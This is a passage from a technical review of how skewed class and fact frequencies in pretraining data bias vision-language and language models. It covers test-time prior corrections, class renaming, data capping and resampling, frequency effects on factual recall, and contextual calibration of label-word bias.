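| MARS | 68.5% | 67.7% | 67.2% |

At an imbalance factor of 50, four of the seven earlier methods performed worse than no adaptation. With balanced data, the assumption is correct and does little harm. On three datasets, CAP reached 86.0% and MARS 86.3%, compared with 79.4% for zero-shot CLIP.

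MARS keeps the original CLIP as a fixed reference during training. It first computes the average feature vector of the images that zero-shot CLIP assigns to each class. Suppose CLIP gives a photograph a probability of 0.7 for "beaver" and 0.3 for "otter", and the adapted model changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. If the photograph's features are closer to the "beaver" average than to the "otter" average, MARS treats the 0.3 rise in "otter" as unsupported and reverses part of it. The amount reversed depends on how often shifts from "beaver" to "otter" are unsupported across the whole dataset. If 80% of them are, MARS returns 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.24 to "beaver", and the training target becomes (0.64, 0.36).

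A second stage trains another small module. This stage mostly preserves the first stage's predictions for classes that the model predicts often, but relies more on new pseudo-labels for classes that the model predicts rarely. On three of the datasets, averaged over the three imbalance factors, the first stage alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 62.0%, and both stages together raised it to 70.5%. The gains were smaller on large long-tailed datasets, such as ImageNet-LT, where accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.0%. MARS retrains parts of the model, so its gains cannot all come from removing prediction bias.

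A single set of class shares is less useful when an image can have several labels. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors*, therefore let the correction depend on what else the image contains. They take the most confident label a and change the logit of every other label k by

log P(k | a) − log P(k),

which is the pointwise mutual information of the two labels. When the model is confident that it sees a tennis ball, for example, the correction favours "tennis racket" over "squash racket". The probabilities come from running averages of CLIP's predictions on earlier images. With ViT-B/16, mean average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks the correct labels above the others, rose from 62.6 to 71.8.

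### When the skew comes from examples supplied at test time

TabPFN, a model for tabular data, can have a similar bias from a different source. Its developers pretrain it on artificial datasets. To classify a new row, the model takes the row and a table of labelled examples as input, then predicts the label without changing its parameters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment*, found that it often favours the majority class among these examples too strongly.

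The relevant prior is therefore easy to count, unlike CLIP's pretraining prior. The unknown is the target prior. Lee and colleagues' correction, DistPFN, uses the model's own prediction for each row instead. A web summary of the paper gives the rule as

P_new(y) ∝ P(y)² / s(y),

where P is the original prediction and s is the class share among the supplied examples. This is the usual formula, P(y) · t(y) / s(y), with the prediction P(y) in place of t(y). Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker's method would give the same result after one correction if its batch consisted of a single row.

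The class with the highest P(y)² / s(y) also has the highest P(y) / √s(y), so DistPFN gives the same answers as logit adjustment with Menon and colleagues' tuning factor τ set to ½. Suppose 80% of the supplied rows describe beavers, the rest describe otters, and the model gives a new row probabilities of 0.7 for "beaver" and 0.3 for "otter". Full logit adjustment for a balanced target changes the answer to "otter". DistPFN changes the probabilities to 0.58 and 0.42, which keeps the answer as "beaver". DistPFN switches to "otter" only if the original probability of "beaver" is below two thirds.

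Such a half-strength correction is a compromise between assuming the target has the same class shares as the examples and assuming it is balanced. A variant, DistPFN-T, adjusts the strength according to how far the prediction differs from the examples' class shares. Lee and colleagues tested both methods on more than 250 datasets and report large improvements under label shift and good performance without it. According to Lee's conference slides, datasets with a stronger shift gained more.

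Sometimes the user cannot count the training examples in each class either, because someone else trained the model and did not share the data. *Prior-Free Tabular Test-Time Adaptation* (He and Shi, 2026) addresses this case for tabular data with a method that estimates both the training and target priors.

### Choosing a method and avoiding harm

The methods differ mainly in which prior the user has to supply or assume.

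| Method | Pretraining prior, q | Prior of labelled examples, s | Target prior, t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting log q | Estimated from labelled task images | Not used | Assumed even |
| GLA | Estimated from labelled task images | Counted | Assumed even, or supplied |
| OTTER | Not needed | Not used | Supplied |
| Frolic | Estimated from unlabelled images | Not used | Assumed even |
| MARS | Not needed | Not used | Not supplied |
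| DistPFN | Not needed | Counted in the supplied examples | Replaced by each prediction |

A park service with a recent survey count of the beavers and otters in its river could use OTTER. If it has no survey but has a few labelled photographs, it could estimate q from some of them and test the corrected model on the rest. The test photographs should have the same mix of animals as the river, because a balanced test set will favour a correction towards equal shares even if the real shares are uneven.

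Such a correction does harm once the target is uneven enough, and that point depends on how well the model separates the classes. In a simulation by Shin and colleagues, for example, there are two classes and one measurement, x, which is normally distributed within each class with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1 for the frequent class, which makes up 90% of the training data, and −1 for the rare class. The best classifier for the training data predicts the frequent class whenever x is above about −1.1. Subtracting the log prior moves this boundary to 0. The normal distribution then gives the accuracy for any target.

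| Share of the frequent class in the target | Without correction | With log prior subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 84% |
| 73% | 84% | 84% |
| 90% | 93% | 84% |

The correction raises accuracy when the frequent class makes up less than about 73% of the target data. If the target data is as skewed as the training data, the correction lowers accuracy by nine points, even though the model is calibrated and the prior is exactly right. A user may still accept that loss if missing the rare class is the more serious error, since the classifier recognises 84% of rare-class examples with the correction and only 46% without it.

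## Correcting the class names, the data and the pretraining

A per-class offset adds no information about a rare class. A user can add some by giving the class a better name or training a classifier on images of it. A developer can also change the pretraining data to make the class less rare.

### Replacing a name with a more common one

REAL-Prompt, the simpler half of the REAL method by Parashar and colleagues, replaces each class name with the synonym that occurs most often in the pretraining captions. "Cash machine", for example, becomes "ATM". The synonyms come from the same ChatGPT lists as the method's concept counts, but REAL-Prompt counts each synonym separately. Some suggestions are too broad, such as "big cat" for a tiger, which a model could confuse with the ImageNet class "tabby cat". A filter therefore keeps a synonym only if its text vector is closer to that of the original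 class name than to that of any other class name in the task.

The table shows the effect on a CLIP ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M. The tail is again the 20% of classes with the lowest counts in each dataset, and gains are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Original names | Most frequent synonyms | Head gain | Tail gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 68.0% | 76.6% | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| Satellite images | 51.5% | 57.5% | −0.7 | 18.0 |
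| Textures | 54.5% | 59.9% | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Cars | 79.2% | 82.7% | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Pets | 86.7% | 88.8% | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Aircraft | 16.7% | 18.0% | 1.9 | −1.1 |
| ImageNet | 62.9% | 63.6% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Bird species | 63.8% | 64.0% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Food | 80.9% | 81.0% | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The average over the eight datasets other than birds rose from 62.6% to 66.0%, a large gain for a method that needs no labelled images or training. The method costs about ten cents in ChatGPT fees per 1,000 classes. CuPL, an earlier method that adds generated descriptions of each class to the prompt, costs about five dollars and was less accurate on flowers, at 65.8%.

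Averaged over all nine datasets, the tail gained 4.3 points without hurting the head, which gained 2.1. Nearly all of the difference comes from the satellite image dataset, which has only ten classes. Without it, the tail gained 2.6 points and the head 2.5. Frequent classes can have poor names too, and a better name helps them just as much.

### The frequency of a word and of a thing

Writing "ATM" instead of "cash machine" does not change the pretraining images or Parashar and colleagues' concept frequency, which already includes all the synonyms. If accuracy depended only on how often a thing appears in the data, renaming it would not affect accuracy. The gains on flowers and textures therefore show that some of CLIP's errors come from the name the user chose.

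These results don't prove that the rarity of the name is to blame, because a more common name is often also clearer. Parashar and colleagues asked two image generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL, for a "thorn apple", which is a flower. DALL-E 3 added thorns to the flower, and Stable Diffusion XL drew an apple with thorns. Both produced the right flower when the prompt said "datura". The generators had evidently learned what the flower looks like, but "thorn apple" is misleading however often it occurs. Separating the two effects would require comparing synonyms that are equally clear but differ in frequency.

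The most frequent synonym can also be the wrong one. For a cougar, "puma" might be chosen because the sportswear brand makes the word more frequent. The filter would not detect this, since it compares a synonym only with the other classes in the task.

The results on birds suggest that renaming classes has limits. Tail classes were 29 points less accurate than head classes, and renaming closed almost none of that gap. Many bird species probably have only one common English name, so there is no better name to use. If so, their low accuracy must come from that name's poor text vector or from weak image features.

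Renaming a class changes its text vector but not the image features, so it cannot fix weak representation. It can reduce prediction bias caused by a poor name. It can also correct the text vector's direction, which an offset cannot do.

### Rewriting the prompt for one rare class

A prompt can describe the image as well as name the classes. *C-GAP* (Fernandez, Jahangiri and Sekeh, 2026) tries this with open-vocabulary detectors, which draw boxes around the objects named in a text. The aim is to improve detection of one rare class per dataset, such as bicycles at a road junction where about 80% of the objects are cars. A class that is rare in the test images need not be rare in the pretraining data, and buses and bicycles probably are not.

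C-GAP leaves the detector unchanged and works on the text:

1. A vision-language model describes each image and estimates how many objects of each class it contains. The two texts together form the first prompt.
2. The detector processes all the images with these prompts, and C-GAP measures its average precision on the rare class. This score rewards a detector for finding the objects and ranking correct boxes above false ones. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box sufficiently.
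3. The vision-language model rewrites every prompt, with the score as feedback. After up to 15 rounds, C-GAP keeps the set of prompts with the best score.

The table gives average precision on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, for three of the four detectors. The rare class is the bus, and the overall score is the mean over five classes.

| Detector | Bus, first prompt | Bus, C-GAP | All classes, first prompt | All classes, C-GAP |
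|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World | 17.7 | 32.1 | 14.2 | 24.1 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 53.6 | 63.0 | 40.7 | 38.5 |
| OWLv2 | 75.8 | 77.1 | 56.2 | 56.1 |

OmDet-Turbo's bus score rose by 9.5 points, but its overall score fell by 2.1, so the other four classes must have lost about 5 points each on average. YOLO-World improved overall, but it started from a very low score.

The reported gains are probably too high, because Fernandez and colleagues select the best round on the same images they use to report the result. The score can therefore never fall below that of the first prompt. Even if all 16 sets of prompts were equally good and their scores differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the best would score about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. The noise may be large, because each COCO run used 100 images, of which only about five showed a bus. In a separate test on images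 that all contained buses, YOLO-World gained 7.9 points instead of 14.4, and OmDet-Turbo gained nothing.

Fernandez and colleagues call C-GAP annotation-free, but computing average precision requires the true boxes. Someone with those labels could also use them to set an offset or train a classifier. C-GAP shows that a frozen detector can be very sensitive to its prompt, and a better prompt may correct a bias against a class. It provides no evidence about skew in the pretraining data, and it cannot improve the detector's features.

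### Fetching images from the pretraining data

REAL-Linear, the second half of REAL, gives the model images of each class as well as a better name. The images come from the pretraining data, so the user needs no labelled images from the task:

1. Search the captions for all the synonyms of each class.
2. Rank the captions found by how close their text vectors are to the average vector of the synonyms, and keep the 500 best image-text pairs per class.
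3. Train a linear classifier, which has one vector per class, on CLIP's frozen features. The training examples are the vectors of both the fetched images and the class names.
4. Add the new class vectors to those from REAL-Prompt.

The names matter in the third step because the fetched images look different from those of the task. A classifier trained on the fetched images alone did no better on average than the original zero-shot model, and its accuracy on satellite images fell from 51.5% to 15.6%. The synonyms matter in the first step too. Searching only for the original names lowered average accuracy from 67.8% to 64.2%, and accuracy on cars from 84.4% to 71.1%.

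The next table gives mean accuracy over the nine datasets for the model trained on LAION-400M.

| Method | Head | Tail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 65.7% | 52.5% | 13.2 |
| REAL-Prompt | 67.8% | 56.8% | 11.0 |
| REAL-Linear | 72.5% | 56.0% | 16.5 |

REAL-Linear raised accuracy in both groups, but the head gained almost twice as much as the tail, so training on equal numbers of images per class widened the gap it was meant to close. Part of this is due to the satellite dataset. LAION-400M yielded at most one image each for "annual crop" and "herbaceous vegetation", and the few satellite pictures it contains are much sharper than the blurred test images. But the gap also grows without the satellite dataset, from 9.7 to 12.2 points. A class that is rare in the pretraining data has fewer suitable images to retrieve, and more of those found may be wrong.

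REAL-Linear did better on the birds, raising accuracy by about 10 points in both the head and the tail, where new names had hardly helped. The image network was the same throughout, so its features must have contained information about these species that the text vectors did not use. Some of the apparent weakness in the features was therefore a fault of the classifier. REAL-Linear doesn't train the image network, so it cannot help where the features themselves are too poor.

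REACT, an earlier method, also fetches pretraining images, but it finds them by comparing feature vectors instead of searching captions. It then fine-tunes CLIP itself. Parashar and colleagues compared the resources the two methods need for ImageNet.

| | REACT | REAL-Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 10 TB | 25 GB |
| Time to fetch the images | 200 hours | 6 hours |
| Training images | 10 million | 0.5 million |
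| Training time | 256 hours | 2 minutes |

REAL-Linear was also more accurate on average across eight datasets, at 67.8% against 65.5% for the better version of REACT. REACT did better on cars, at 88.5% against 84.4%. The car classes have names like "Audi S6 Sedan 2011", which few captions contain in full, so a caption search finds few images.

The method depends on open data. Someone using OpenAI's CLIP would have to fetch images from LAION or a similar dataset, which may lack the same classes. Fetching 100 images per class instead of 500 lowered average accuracy over the nine datasets by only 0.9 points.

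### Capping common subjects

Developers can also reduce the imbalance before pretraining. MetaCLIP's developers capped the number of image-text pairs per search phrase (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023, *Demystifying CLIP Data*). The 500,000 phrases, called entries, come from Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary of word meanings.

A search for these entries in web captions produced 1.6 billion pairs with 5.6 billion matches, since a caption can match several entries. The 16,000 entries with more than 20,000 matches each accounted for about 95% of all matches. "Photo" alone had 54 million, while 114,000 entries had none.

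The sampling rule gives each entry e a probability of min(1, t / n_e), where n_e is its number of matches and t is the cap of 20,000. A pair stays in the data if at least one of its entries selects it. The probability of keeping a pair is therefore

1 − Π_e (1 − min(1, t / n_e)),

with the product running over all the entries in its caption. Suppose "dog" has 10 million matches and "otter" has 15,000. The rule keeps a caption that matches only "photo" and "dog" about 0.24% of the time. If the caption also mentions an otter, the rule always keeps it.

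The cap limits how many pairs are selected for each entry, but an entry also appears in pairs selected for other entries. For example, every pair whose caption mentions a dog and something rare stays in the data. Images also show things their captions omit, and some things have several entries. Common things therefore stay overrepresented, while over half of the entries have fewer than 50 pairs.

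Even this partial balancing made a considerable difference. Xu and colleagues trained one ViT-B/32 model on the whole matched pool and another on the 400 million pairs left after capping. Each model processed 12.8 billion pairs, counting repeats.

| Test | Whole pool | Capped |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.9% | 65.5% |
| Bird species | 50.8% | 63.4% |
| Aircraft | 19.9% | 26.8% |
| Flowers | 64.5% | 68.5% |
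| Scenes (SUN) | 65.8% | 63.0% |
| Cars | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| Mean of 26 tests | 56.6% | 58.2% |

The capped model was better on average with a quarter of the data, but it lost 6.3 points on cars. Moderate changes to the cap had little effect. ImageNet accuracy was 65.5% with a cap of 15,000 and 65.4% with a cap of 35,000.

A second comparison used a larger pool. A cap of 20,000 yielded one billion pairs, and a cap of 170,000 yielded 2.5 billion, with the extra pairs mostly covering common subjects. Xu and colleagues again kept the amount of training the same. With the higher cap, a ViT-B/16 model's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 71.4% on birds and rose from 79.3% to 82.9% on cars, while its ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. The choice of cap therefore affects which subjects the model does well on more than it affects overall accuracy.

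### A separate cap for each language

A single cap does not work for languages with very different amounts of data. If the most common entry in a small language has 100,000 matches, a cap of 170,000 removes nothing, and common subjects dominate that language's data. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ext了ends the method to more than 300 languages by giving each language its own cap. In the English data, entries below the cap account for 6% of all matches, and the other caps are chosen to keep that share the same. For each language, the method sorts the entries from rarest to most common, adds up their matches until the total reaches 6% of all matches in that language, and sets the cap at the match count of the last entry added.

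The test used a ViT-B/32 model and a fixed amount of training. Using the English cap for every language gave 61.1% accuracy on ImageNet, and using a separate cap for each language gave 64.7%. On Babel-ImageNet, which translates the ImageNet classes into 280 languages, accuracy was 31.5% either way. The separate caps mainly helped English, perhaps because they shrink the other languages' data and leave English a larger share of the training. A model trained only on English still did better on ImageNet, at 67.5%.

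Removing this drawback took a bigger network and more training. The table shows results for a ViT-H/14 model, which has a larger image network than any of OpenAI's CLIP models. The last column shows results on a test of landmarks from around the world.

| Training data | Pairs processed | ImageNet | Babel-ImageNet | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 80.4% | – | 52.8% |
| All languages | 13 billion | 79.5% | 47.1% | 65.8% |
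| All languages | 29 billion | 81.3% | 50.2% | 69.0% |

With the same amount of training, adding other languages raised accuracy on landmarks by 13 points and lowered it on ImageNet by 0.9. With 2.3 times as much training, which kept the number of English pairs unchanged, accuracy rose on both. The smaller ViT-L/14 lost 0.7 points on ImageNet even with the extra training. So a large enough model can better cover what is rare in English data without losing accuracy on common English classes.

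The landmark result probably comes more from new information than from balancing, since many local landmarks may hardly appear in English captions. Chuang and colleagues average rare and common classes together within each language, so these averages give little evidence about whether the 6% rule helped the rare entries.

### Resampling clusters of similar images

A cap can only remove images, but DynamiCS, the cluster sampling method of Liang and colleagues, also repeats images from small clusters. Accuracy on Let It Wag! was 20.2% when the clusters' shares of the training data stayed mildly skewed and 19.5% when every cluster had the same share.

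The clusters come from the images alone. DINOv2, a model trained without captions, turns each image into a vector, and an algorithm sorts the vectors into 50,000 clusters. DynamiCS then merges clusters whose centres are very close together, which leaves about 11,000. In short training runs, ImageNet accuracy was 33.8% with random sampling, 34.9% with cluster sampling alone, and 39.2% with cluster sampling and merging, so most of the gain depended on merging. A common subject such as dogs can fill hundreds of similar clusters. Without merging, each counts as a separate small cluster, and dogs keep a large share of the data. MetaCLIP has the same problem when two entries name the same thing.

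To see which classes benefit, Liang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet classes by their counts in LAION-400M captions and divided them into 25 groups of 40. DynamiCS was more accurate in every group than random sampling with the same amount of training. They also compared it with RECLIP, a similar low-compute model trained on twice as many samples. DynamiCS was more accurate on the rare classes and almost as accurate on the most frequent ones.

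Results on specialised subjects were more mixed. After training on DataComp, DynamiCS had 65.2% accuracy on birds, compared with 50.7% for random sampling, and 75.9% on flowers, compared with 70.6%. On cars, it had 74.7%, compared with 83.7% for random sampling.

Cars also lost accuracy under MetaCLIP's cap, and the reason may be the same. A particular Audi model can be rare even though photographs of cars are common. Its images sit in large clusters with other cars, and its captions consist of common words such as "Audi" and "sedan", so both methods discard its images along with those of other cars. Balancing by subject can make a rare class rarer if it belongs to a popular subject, and an average over frequency groups may not show this.

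Vocabulary subsampling changes only which classes compete during training, whereas these methods change how often the model sees each image. They can therefore improve the features and the text vectors as well as reduce prediction bias. Zero-shot accuracy doesn't show which of these improved, but one could find out by training the same kind of classifier on the features of both models, as Wen and colleagues did for DINO. Resampling can't help someone who has only a finished model. For a developer, it takes relatively little compute, since grouping the images of LAION-400M took roughly 30 GPU-hours and training took 163, compared with about 10,700 for OpenAI's CLIP.

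### Masking common words in captions

Liang and colleagues compare their formula to one in word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors. Word2vec skips a word that makes up a share f of the text with probability

1 − √(t / f),

where t is a small threshold. With t at 0.00001, training uses only a tenth of the occurrences of a word that makes up 0.1% of the text, and every occurrence of a word with a share below t.

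Mingliang Liang and Martha Larson's CLIPF (2026) shortens the captions in CLIP's pretraining to save computation, and takes word frequency into account when choosing which words to mask. If masking removes mostly common words, "a photo of an otter on a beach" might become "otter beach", so the text network would spend more of its training on the rare name.

Masking of this kind could improve a rare class's text vector, but it does not add any otter pictures. Liang and colleagues therefore place CLIPF among the methods that save computation without balancing the subjects in the data. Masking might also reduce accuracy slightly on head classes, because it can remove a very common word like "dog", leaving the model fewer chances to connect dogs with their name.

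## Answer frequency and label-word bias in language models

Rarity can lower a language model's accuracy in two ways. The model may fail to recall a fact that seldom appeared in its training text, which resembles weak representation because no offset can supply the missing fact. When a user has it sort texts into classes, it may also show a prediction bias, favouring some label words, such as "Positive", before it is given the text to sort.

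### Counting facts and removing them

A fact usually links two things, so in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these were the documents that mention Dante and Florence. Software matched names in the documents to entries in a knowledge base, which took about three weeks for 2.1 terabytes of text. The counts are rough. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

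BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when ten documents mentioned both the question's entity and the answer's, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Its accuracy rose by an average of at least 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents, compared with about 6 for CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. Accuracy depends this strongly on frequency even though language models are usually trained with Adam, which learns rare words faster than gradient descent does.

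A model's accuracy on a question is more closely tied to how often the question's entity and the answer's entity occur together in pretraining documents than to how often either one occurs. The count of each entity also correlates with accuracy, but this correlation disappears among questions whose two entities occur together in fewer than five documents.

To test whether more relevant documents lead to higher accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text. They chose 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted every document that mentioned both entities of a chosen question, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly fell on questions that had few, because the first model had seldom answered those correctly.

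The model evidently learned the answers from those documents. But the experiment removed all of them, so it doesn't show what would happen if a fact appeared in 100 documents instead of 1,000. The deletions also removed about 30% of C4 and shortened training by the same proportion, which may explain a small part of the drop.

### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in arithmetic, where a model could in principle compute an answer it has not read. The researchers asked GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" and counted how often the first number occurs in its training text. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J multiplied correctly 35.9% of the time. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most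 frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth. For addition, accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points.

GPT-J had seen even the rare numbers in this test millions of times. The frequent ones are probably also easier to multiply by, as 10 and 20 are. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. The gap between frequent and rare numbers vanished when the task was converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With eight examples, GPT-J got 99.6% of these conversions right.

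In newer models, the largest possible gap of this kind is much smaller. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports 97.7% to 99.6% accuracy on two-digit arithmetic. Even if all the errors at 97.7% fell on the rarest tenth of the problems, accuracy on those problems would still be 77%. Accuracy was lower with four and six digits, but longer numbers also need more steps, so that drop is weak evidence about the effect of frequency.

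### Newer evidence from open training text

Counting phrases in large text collections has become much faster. The search index Infini-gram returns the number of exact matches for a phrase in about 30 milliseconds. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that such a count is a minimum, because the search misses copies of a sentence that have a different quotation mark or line break. The public index for OLMo-2, a series of models with open training data, also leaves out the data from the last stage of pretraining. *Counting Clues* (2025) notes that capital letters and leading spaces also change the count.

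Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, compared recall of 1,197 facts in 12 languages with document counts from the training text of an earlier OLMo model. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall was 0.93. That probability was presumably calculated over groups of facts, so this is a correlation between averages, like the smooth trend for CLIP.

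Frequency predicted the recall of single facts less well. Liu and colleagues looked for the best frequency cut-off in each language and predicted that the model would recall every fact above it and none below. These predictions were right for 60% to 84% of the facts, depending on the language. In English the figure was 82%, but the model recalled roughly 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it would recall every fact would have been about as accurate. In Catalan, the model recalled 384 facts below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mostly to transfer from English, in which the same facts are often common.

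Rare facts might also be harder for other reasons. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids this problem by stating each fact in two directions. For example, a model may confirm that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but deny that Raul has a sibling named Diego. Both statements contain the same fact and names, so only the order of the names can explain a difference in the model's answers. When only one name was frequent, OLMo-2 models accepted the fact more often if that name came first. The order made no significant difference when both names were frequent.

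Frequency seems to affect the model's internal features as well as its answers. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how well a linear map connects the two sides of a relation, such as companies and their chief executives, inside OLMo models. The map's quality correlated more strongly with how often the two sides occur together (0.82) than with how often the first side (0.66) or the second side (0.59) occurs alone.

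### When a frequent name becomes the default answer

Models can also give a wrong answer too often because it is a frequent name. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models on ordinary text mixed with solved comparisons, such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick the country they had seen more often. Later they tended to pick based on position in the question, and with enough solved comparisons they learned to pick the right country.

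To test whether name frequency caused the early preference for frequent names, Chan and colleagues selected text in which all countries occurred about equally often. The preference became much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. Selecting text this way also changes the topics it covers, so name frequency may not be the only cause.

The same order appeared in OLMo-2 models trained only on ordinary text. At the earliest checkpoint of the largest model (32 billion parameters), frequency explained the answers best in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so the model was not simply learning the easier facts first. The 13- and 32-billion-parameter models eventually learned to answer correctly which country is larger, while the two smaller models kept choosing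 by position.

### What scale, retrieval and reasoning have changed

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare questions. This extends the trend across a several-million-fold increase in model size, and later results suggest the estimate was too pessimistic.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 of the models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the quality of the answers with

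quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S + constant),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation. It implies that a topic ten times rarer needs a model about twice as large for the same quality, since 0.46 / 1.48 = 0.31 and 10^0.31 is about 2.

Large models still do worse on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The rare topic is also a harder test, because ten correct references would cover almost a third of the works on it. S counts publications rather than training documents, which Smith and colleagues could not see.

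A model can give a wrong answer about a fact it has learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. A model "encodes" a fact if it can supply the fact when given the passage leading up to it. It "knows" the fact if it can also answer four separate questions about it without the passage. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro, with facts grouped by how often people view their Wikipedia pages.

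| | Most viewed fifth | Least viewed fifth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Known, among encoded facts, without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Known, among encoded facts, with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

This model does worse on obscure facts mostly because it fails to recall them. Part of the gap between encoding and knowing follows from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded with one success but as known only with four. But the definitions are the same for popular and obscure facts, so they don't by themselves explain why the gap is larger for obscure ones. Failure to encode facts matters more in small models. Gemma 3 with one billion parameters failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion.

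Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, narrowed the gap without new training data. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also found that reasoning raised factual recall in every model tested, with the largest gains in the weaker ones. A question counted as solved if any of several attempts was right, so the gain for a single answer may be smaller. Models that already reason have less to gain from a further prompt. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), prompting GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, to think step by step raised its scores on two sets of factual questions by 1.1 and 1.3 points.

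Reasoning can also make an answer less complete. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested whether models give every account of obscure facts on which sources disagree. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so 5.48% of the time on average, and the best open model with more than a trillion parameters did so 52.38% of the time. In some cases, a reasoning model treated one account as the consensus and left out the other.

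Retrieval lets a model answer a question without having memorized the fact. Kandpal and colleagues used a keyword search to add three Wikipedia paragraphs to each question. Accuracy rose for facts of every frequency, and it rose most for rare ones. The search found the right paragraph slightly less often for rare facts, so accuracy still depended somewhat on frequency.

### Three biases towards label words

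A language model can classify a text without any training on the task. The user writes a prompt with a few solved examples, adds the new text, and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the label words as the next word. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tried this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and described three biases:

- Majority label bias favours the label that is most common among the examples in the prompt.
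- Recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.
- Common token bias favours words that are frequent in the pretraining text. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 labels, the correlation between a word's frequency in Google's book data and the rate of predictions was 0.67.

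Of the three biases, only common token bias comes from skew in the pretraining data. The other two can be just as harmful. Changing only the order of one set of four reviews moved accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

These errors come largely from prediction bias. With one prompt, the model gave "Positive" a high probability for most reviews, good or bad. When Zhao and colleagues raised the threshold for answering "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68, accuracy reached 94%, so the model's probabilities did distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

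### Contextual calibration

Finding that threshold took labelled reviews. Zhao and colleagues' method, contextual calibration, estimates the bias without them. It replaces the new text with something that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the probabilities of the label words. It then divides the probabilities for each real text by these. With C for the rest of the prompt, the score of label y for text x is

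P(y | C, x) / P(y | C, "N/A").

Suppose the model gives "Positive" and "Negative" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 when the input is "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 when the input is a review. Dividing the review probabilities by the "N/A" probabilities gives 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33. Rescaled to add up to one, these are about 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes from "Positive" to "Negative".

This is logit adjustment with the content-free output in place of the pretraining prior q, but that output is not an estimate of q. Reversing the examples in the prompt might change it from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.6), and rewording the prompt can change it too, although the pretraining text is the same. Even the part that comes from pretraining reflects how common the word "positive" is in such a context, and most favourable reviews probably never use that word.

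This mixture is useful for correcting the output because one division can reduce all three biases. The true share of positive reviews in the pretraining text would not reflect the order of the examples. The table shows accuracy for the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters.

| Task | No examples | No examples, calibrated | Eight examples | Eight examples, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
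| News topics (AGNews) | 43.9% | 73.9% | 79.1% | 84.3% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 22.0% | 59.7% | 82.3% | 86.9% |
| Question types (TREC) | 47.4% | 57.4% | 45.6% | 66.9% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 71.6% | 75.8% | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 57.8% | 57.8% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

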